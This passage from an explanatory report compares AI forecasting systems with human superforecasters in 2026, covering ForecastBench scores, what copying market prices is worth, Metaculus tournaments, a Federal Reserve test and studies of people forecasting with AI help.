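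Another objection is that the comparison favors the humans. One reader of the October 2025 post by Bastani and colleagues called it a bit unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median of a crowd, because the median usually beats most of the individuals in it. The reader wanted to see one model compared with one superforecaster, or a crowd with a crowd. This was a good objection to the 2025 results, when FRI was running single models with simple prompts, but it applies less to the leaders of 2026. Cassi combines forecasts from several models, and the system xAI described in January averaged eight forecasts from one model. Both are already crowds, though far less varied than the human one.

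The obvious remedy is to ask superforecasters again. FRI promised a new round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as evidence that AI equals or beats top humans. The latest detailed scores are from August.

Good Judgment expects a repeat of the 2024 design to "merely reset the clock". It wants a continuing contest in which its own teams and the leading models answer the same questions at the same time, with updates, several question formats, and topics nominated by public and private decision-makers. Hatch says the company has an open invitation to the AI labs but has had no reply. Good Judgment sells superforecasts and owns the trademark on the word, so it has an interest in the rules. The AI companies have interests too. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster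 without waiting for the future* (2026), for example, advertises an agent that is ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench.

The organizers of any new round will also have to decide what counts as a human forecast. De Neufville (2026) observes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Allowing AI would mean comparing people who use it with AI alone. A ban would be hard to enforce among people working at home for nine days, and it would take away a tool they normally use.

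### What copying the market is worth

Good Judgment also suspects that the leading systems owe their scores to market prices. GPT-4.5 had mostly repeated the prices in its prompt, and Good Judgment complained that FRI's July post did not mention this. The Brier score can't show whether this suspicion is right because, as *Beyond Brier* points out, a forecaster who repeats an accurate price scores almost as well as one who reasoned independently to the same number.

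In August 2026, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by only copying market prices. The difficulty adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, and FRI then adds back the average difficulty, which was 0.0769. Submitting the market price from the day forecasts are due therefore gives a score of 0.0769. The price supplied with the question is ten days older, and its Brier score was 0.0076 worse on average, so copying it gives 0.0845. That is a Brier Index of (1 − √0.0845) × 100%, or 70.9%.

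| Forecast on market questions, 11 August 2026 | Brier score minus the market's | After adding 0.0769 | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the price supplied with the question | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9% |
| Copy of the price on the due date | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3% |
| Superforecasters (median) | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6% |
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6% |

Simply copying market prices can't explain Cassi's score, because even a system that looked up the price on the due date would get only 72.3%. Using prices more cleverly might explain it. A question on Manifold, where people bet with play money, may also be on Polymarket with a more accurate price, and a system that found that price could beat Manifold without any insight into the event. Good Judgment calls this "aggregating market prices with extra steps". Outside teams don't have to publish their methods, so nobody can rule this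 out.

The superforecasters were given market prices too, one with each of the 90 market questions in the human set, and they used them. One superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Cassi could also look up a more recent price, but so could a superforecaster with a web browser.

Most AI entries would have done better by copying. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no better than the 70.9% for repeating the supplied price. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. (Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown. The test actually uses the due-date price, which is ten days fresher, so it is a little harsh on systems that couldn't search.)

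None of the 527 entries did significantly better than the market after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Some correction is necessary because a few of several hundred forecasters will beat the market by luck. But under this correction a single standout needs a p-value below about 0.0001, and Dominus's method of redrawing the questions 2,000 times can't produce one below 0.0005. A lone winner could therefore hardly have passed, so the result is weak evidence about whether one or two entries really beat the market.

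Without the correction, the p-value is 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers these values fair to quote because others had singled out both before the analysis. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, who have been the reference group since 2024, but not really for Cassi, which FRI singled out in July because it topped the same leaderboard. The best of several hundred entries is usually somewhat lucky as well as good, so Cassi's margin over the market will probably shrink on new questions. Its lead over the superforecasters is only 0.0047 on the Brier scale, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely.

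### How the market lead changed hands

In April Good Judgment had called the superforecasters' edge on market questions "striking", at 80.3% against 75.8% for Cassi. By August they had 75.6% and Cassi had 76.6%. The superforecasters' score fell only because the average difficulty that FRI adds back rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved:

April: (1 − √(0.0561 − 0.0173)) × 100% = 80.3%

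August: (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100% = 75.6%

Cassi got ahead by entering a better system, not through this change, since FRI adds the same amount to everyone's score. In April, Cassi's best score was 75.8%, slightly below the 76.3% that copying the due-date price would have earned. The entry that overtook the superforecasters dates from the 10 May round. It first passed them on 29 June, 50 days later, as soon as the waiting period for new entries ended.

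By August, the forecasts in Cassi's entry had had only three months to resolve, while the superforecasters' had had two years. Cassi's market score is therefore based on questions that resolved quickly. This may or may not make Cassi look better than it is, because market forecasts are also more accurate for events that are close. Good Judgment had already warned in April that the questions resolved so far were skewed toward short horizons.

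Some newer evidence suggests that superforecasters can improve on market prices. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts with Polymarket prices for 16 races on the day before the election, but includes no AI system. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still too close to call. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in the Democrat, and the Democrat won each time. One correct judgment about the national mood could explain their advantage in all four, so the 16 races provide less evidence than 16 independent forecasts would.

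As far as is known, FRI has not publicly disputed Dominus's figures, and Dominus mainly objects to people who quote the scores without context. Dominus would like FRI to mark the score for copying on the leaderboard. This would become more useful if FRI retires the Baseline leaderboard, which ranks models without market prices, as it told Dominus it plans to do.

### Yes-or-no questions, and what clients ask

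Good Judgment says these are the wrong questions, even if AI systems have matched superforecasters on them. FRI's July post gave two examples of market questions, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases contain much of the information needed to answer both. Good Judgment's clients ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, for which there is much less data.

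This is a fair description of many of the questions, but if it makes Cassi's lead in July less impressive, it does the same for the superforecasters' lead on market questions in April. Good Judgment emphasized that April lead and called market questions the category closest to its clients' needs, though it did mention then that some were really dataset questions.

The more important disagreement is over whether AI does worse where data is scarce. Hatch says that nobody has run a head-to-head test on such questions, so anyone declaring a winner is guessing. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, used to think that language models lacked the judgment for forecasting but has changed his mind. He argues that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, and that AI doesn't need this shortcut. For one tournament question that would have looked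 short of data to most human forecasters, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic from the election board's PDFs. Some questions have no relevant document in any language, but his argument suggests that fewer questions lack data than it appears.

Forecasters on ForecastBench also give only the probability of a yes. Good Judgment says that most of its client work involves several possible outcomes or a range of values. FRI plans to add *quantile questions*, in which forecasters give the value that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. Bastani and colleagues give the example of the 95th percentile for the change in Apple's share price over seven days. A forecaster who gives −6% for the 5th percentile and +7% for the 95th puts the chance of a change between those figures at 90%. FRI promised these questions for fall 2026, along with the new superforecaster round.

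Alexander's November essay, based on conversations with people at FRI, distinguishes two kinds of forecast that could help decision-makers judge what will happen if they do something. One, the *conditional forecast*, gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. FRI found in tests about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. FRI is working on a benchmark that should allow a better comparison within months.

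A *causal forecast* estimates the effect of one event on another, which can be quite different from how likely the second event is given the first. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad. A bad economy would then be more likely after a Democratic win, even if the win didn't cause it. One remedy is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of circumstances, including the state of the economy before the election, and compare cases that differ only in who won. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask a person to forecast, but an AI system can forecast them all at extra cost.

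Conditional and causal forecasts are difficult to check because history happens only once. FRI's researchers are using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on from there many times to see what difference it makes. Predicting a game is easier than predicting the world, so a good score in Freeciv would not prove much about a system's ability to forecast elections. But the game can give a first measure of how much less accurate AI systems are at conditional and causal forecasts than at ordinary ones. Alexander sees no obvious reason why that gap would be different in the real world, but a test inside the game can't confirm this.

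## Live tournaments against people, and people forecasting with AI help

ForecastBench compares current AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. Metaculus, a forecasting site that supplies some of ForecastBench's questions, avoids this time gap in its FutureEval tournaments, where AI systems (which Metaculus calls bots) and professional forecasters answer the same new questions at the same time. Outside developers build most of the bots and, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, compete for $175,000 in prizes a year.

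### How FutureEval works

In spring 2026, Metaculus gave the bots 327 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. It also gave 100 of them, picked at random, to ten "Pro Forecasters". The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

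The main comparison is between a team of all ten Pros and a team of ten bots. Metaculus picks the ten bots with the highest total scores on the questions that the Pros did not get. The best ten of more than a hundred bots will have had some luck, and choosing them on separate questions keeps that luck from carrying over into the comparison. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

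The *head-to-head score* compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots give an event 60%, the Pros give it 70%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.7), or about −15. Metaculus averages the scores over all the shared questions. The last column of this table shows each average converted into a probability.

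| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the outcome if the Pros gave it 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 | 69.8% |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is a rough calculation from that p-value, and it includes real differences in either direction. For example, where the Pros say 70%, the bots' true level could be anywhere from about 66% to 74%.

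The bots' improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be due to chance. The series has no score for the months in between, so it can't show whether the change was sudden.

### How close the bots are

The spring result looks less close when measured by questions won. The Pros did better on 64% of the 99 questions that Metaculus could score. If the teams were equally likely to win each question, a split this lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. The teams were nearly level on average because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

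The head-to-head score is very sensitive to such large wins. If the Pros give an event a 10% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the score for that question is −230. That alone lowers the average over 99 questions by 2.3 points, more than the whole gap in spring. The Pros were therefore usually a little better, but the bots gained more from the questions with big differences, and a few such questions could have changed the result.

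Individual Pros also still did better than individual bots. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking. In summer, the ten Pros took six of the top ten, including the first four. This ranking adds up points over all questions, which hurts bots that miss some. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score than six of the Pros but came 15th because it answered only 71 questions.

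Pooling forecasts from a few bots improved the score, but adding many weaker bots lowered it. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about the same as the top-ten team of 2024.

Better models explain part of the bots' progress, and so does the software around them, which searches for information, runs several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus enters its own bots, which run different models with one simple search and a fixed prompt. The best of these came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers' systems overtook them. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots that spring.

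FutureEval also includes multiple-choice and numerical questions, which ForecastBench lacks. In spring the bot team scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions, −5.02 on multiple-choice questions and +3.47 on numerical ones. A year earlier it had trailed badly on all three. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numerical ones, so the differences between types may be noise, but there is no sign that numerical questions are a particular weakness of AI.

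In July 2026 Good Judgment cited Metaculus to support its case, noting that the Pros had led every contest "by a large margin". Metaculus didn't publish the much closer spring result until September. Good Judgment also remarked that the questions are all short-term, so they can't show who is better at forecasting years ahead. This still applies, as the spring questions resolved by May.

Metaculus Pros are also a different group from Good Judgment's superforecasters. Metaculus chooses them for their record on its site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Both groups have proven records, but nobody has compared them on these questions, so a tie with the Pros doesn't necessarily mean a tie with superforecasters.

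### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, including bots, but bots can't win prizes. Each season, entrants forecast about fifty questions, such as who will win the elections in Nepal.

People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a system from the company Preseen came third. In July, Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reported that Metaculus forecasters gave bots a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August, bots held first place and four other places in the top ten. AI systems finished first and second in September, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) noted that no AI had won before.

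A win like this shows that an AI system can finish ahead of more than a thousand entrants, many of them skilled. It is weaker evidence about which forecaster is best, because luck has a large effect on scores over fifty questions, and the top entry out of a thousand has usually been lucky. De Neufville, who works with Preseen and might be expected to promote the results, calls them "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

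Comparing results across tournaments helps show how much luck matters. Alexander found that two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. Another of Preseen's systems, Preseen-Chestnut, had dropped to 40th. Only 54 entrants in spring forecast more than three quarters of the questions. If all 54 had returned in summer with equal skill, about two of the spring top ten would have placed in the top ten again by luck, not many fewer than the four that did.

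The winner's performance is also a poor guide to that of a typical AI system. Metaculus entered a simple bot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the spring Cup, and *AI forecasting in 2026* gives its rank as 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 most active entrants, which put it in the bottom half of that group. Most entrants answer too few questions to collect many points, so the bot's place in the top 3% mostly reflects that it kept answering questions.

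Trading profits have a similar problem. Alexander met a founder who said that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The founder did not expect to repeat this, because the system had already taken the easy profits. People hear more about traders who win than about those who lose. Profits also depend on speed, since an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, which a person with equally good judgment couldn't do.

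### The Federal Reserve test

Markets are harder to beat on questions that professional investors follow closely. The Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, market prices and Good Judgment's superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward. Good Judgment describes the test in its July reply to FRI. The AI system did about as well as the market. Harford (2026) likewise writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that AI does no better or worse than the market on interest rates.

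This was a backtest, though the newspaper took steps to keep later information from the AI. Any remaining leak would have helped the AI, so its failure to beat the market is more believable than a win would have been.

The AI system's written reasoning suggests why it only tied. Before the April 2026 meeting it "relied heavily on market-based trackers", and before the September 2025 meeting it started from Polymarket prices and a tracker of interest rate futures. A system that starts from the market price and rarely moves far from it will score about the same as the market.

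According to Good Judgment, the superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The Fed did cut rates. But if the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better by only 0.0064, and it would have been worse by 0.15 if the Fed had not cut. Forecasting 100% was better than 92% only if the true chance was above 96%, which can't be determined from one meeting. The Fed made just 13 scheduled decisions between November 2024 and April 2026, most of them widely expected, so the test gives limited evidence about small differences in skill.

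Good Judgment's other example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures markets swung toward pricing in no more rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. This happened before the period that the newspaper tested, so it provides no direct comparison with the AI, but it illustrates the company's argument that people can resist an overreaction that an AI tied to market prices would follow. The argument applies to systems that rely on market prices, as this one did, and a developer could build one that doesn't.

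### Does AI make human forecasters better?

People compete against AI in the contests, but most forecasters can also use AI to help them. The best-known experiment on this is *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), by Schoenegger, Park, Karger, Trott and Tetlock. They randomly assigned 991 people to one of three AI assistants and asked them six forecasting questions. Participants could consult the assistant as much as they liked.

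The first assistant had instructions to follow the habits of superforecasters. The second was deliberately bad, with instructions to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group got an older, weaker model that didn't give numerical forecasts.

People with either of the two stronger assistants were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group. Surprisingly, the deliberately biased assistant helped about as much as the good one. People may have benefited from having a capable model to talk to and ignored its worst advice, or any reasonable number may have been a useful starting point for people who would otherwise have guessed wildly. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the control group's assistant was a weaker model and also didn't give numbers. There was also no group working without AI, so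 the experiment measured only the benefit of a better assistant over a worse one.

One of the six questions had a large effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased one by 29%, which is closer to what one would expect. But the researchers found this outlier after seeing the data, and with only six questions, a single one will often change the results. They called for more research into how robust the effect is. They also found no consistent evidence that AI helped weaker forecasters more or made everyone's forecasts too similar.

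*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) looked at the reverse case, in which people help the AI. It first compared the median forecast of 12 language models with that of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. The difference was not statistically significant, and an additional test found the two crowds equivalent, but only within fairly wide limits. The models also gave "yes" a probability above 50% on average, although the outcomes were almost evenly split.

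The researchers then showed the human median to two of the models, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and let them revise their forecasts. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but simply averaging each model's original forecast with the human median improved accuracy more.

### Do people still add anything?

Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and most of the participants were not top forecasters. No published trial appears to have tested the harder case, a skilled forecaster working with an equally skilled AI, using 2026 systems. Such a trial would need three groups answering the same questions: skilled people alone, the AI alone, and skilled people with the AI.

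Arithmetic gives part of the answer. If people forecast h and the AI forecasts m, the Brier score of the average of the two is:

score of the average = average of the two scores − (h − m)² ÷ 4

The last term can only improve the score. If people and AI are equally accurate, their average beats both unless they agree on every question. Suppose each has a Brier score of 0.10 and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. The average scores 0.10 − 0.04 ÷ 4 = 0.09. That 0.01 gain equals more than seven months of progress at the rate of 0.016 a year that FRI estimated for the best models in 2025.

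Averaging helps less as the AI's lead over people grows. If the AI's score improves to 0.08 while people stay at 0.10, the simple average beats the AI only when their forecasts typically differ by more than 20 percentage points. An average that gives the AI more weight would stay useful for longer. Even a less accurate forecaster can improve a combined forecast. Alur and colleagues found that their AIA Forecaster was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, but that combining the two beat the prices alone.

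Averaging human and AI forecasts can't correct a mistake that both make. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and an AI solved one in September.

The formula also assumes that people forecast independently and that someone then combines the numbers. In practice, a person usually reads the AI's forecast and decides whether to change it, which may work less well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Few of the tasks were like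 geopolitical forecasting, and the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that letting people revise AI forecasts will keep improving them as AI gets better.

Good Judgment thinks it will. The company uses AI throughout its work, from writing questions to drafting reports, but always keeps people involved in its forecasts for clients. It says it has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters in that work, though it admits the sample is small. It hasn't published the figures, and it has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasting. Its best argument is the one about Silicon Valley Bank. If people and AI make different kinds of mistakes, the last term in the formula is large, and people remain useful even when the AI is just as accurate.

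De Neufville also thinks people can catch mistakes that AI forecasters make. AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can, are sometimes overconfident, and miss connections that another forecaster would make. But he thinks these flaws are probably fixable, and he now asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

Cost will often decide whether people use an AI system or human superforecasters. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast from FutureSearch's system on whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and got it in five minutes. The forecast was 7%, compared with 8.8% from Preseen's system and between 5% and 10% from a human superforecaster. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, which makes sense for a central bank or a large investor but not for someone with a casual question.

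Harford sees value in people continuing to forecast, regardless of accuracy, because working through a forecast makes experts and decision-makers think carefully about the future together. They miss this if they only ask a machine for the number. He cites research by Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarized.
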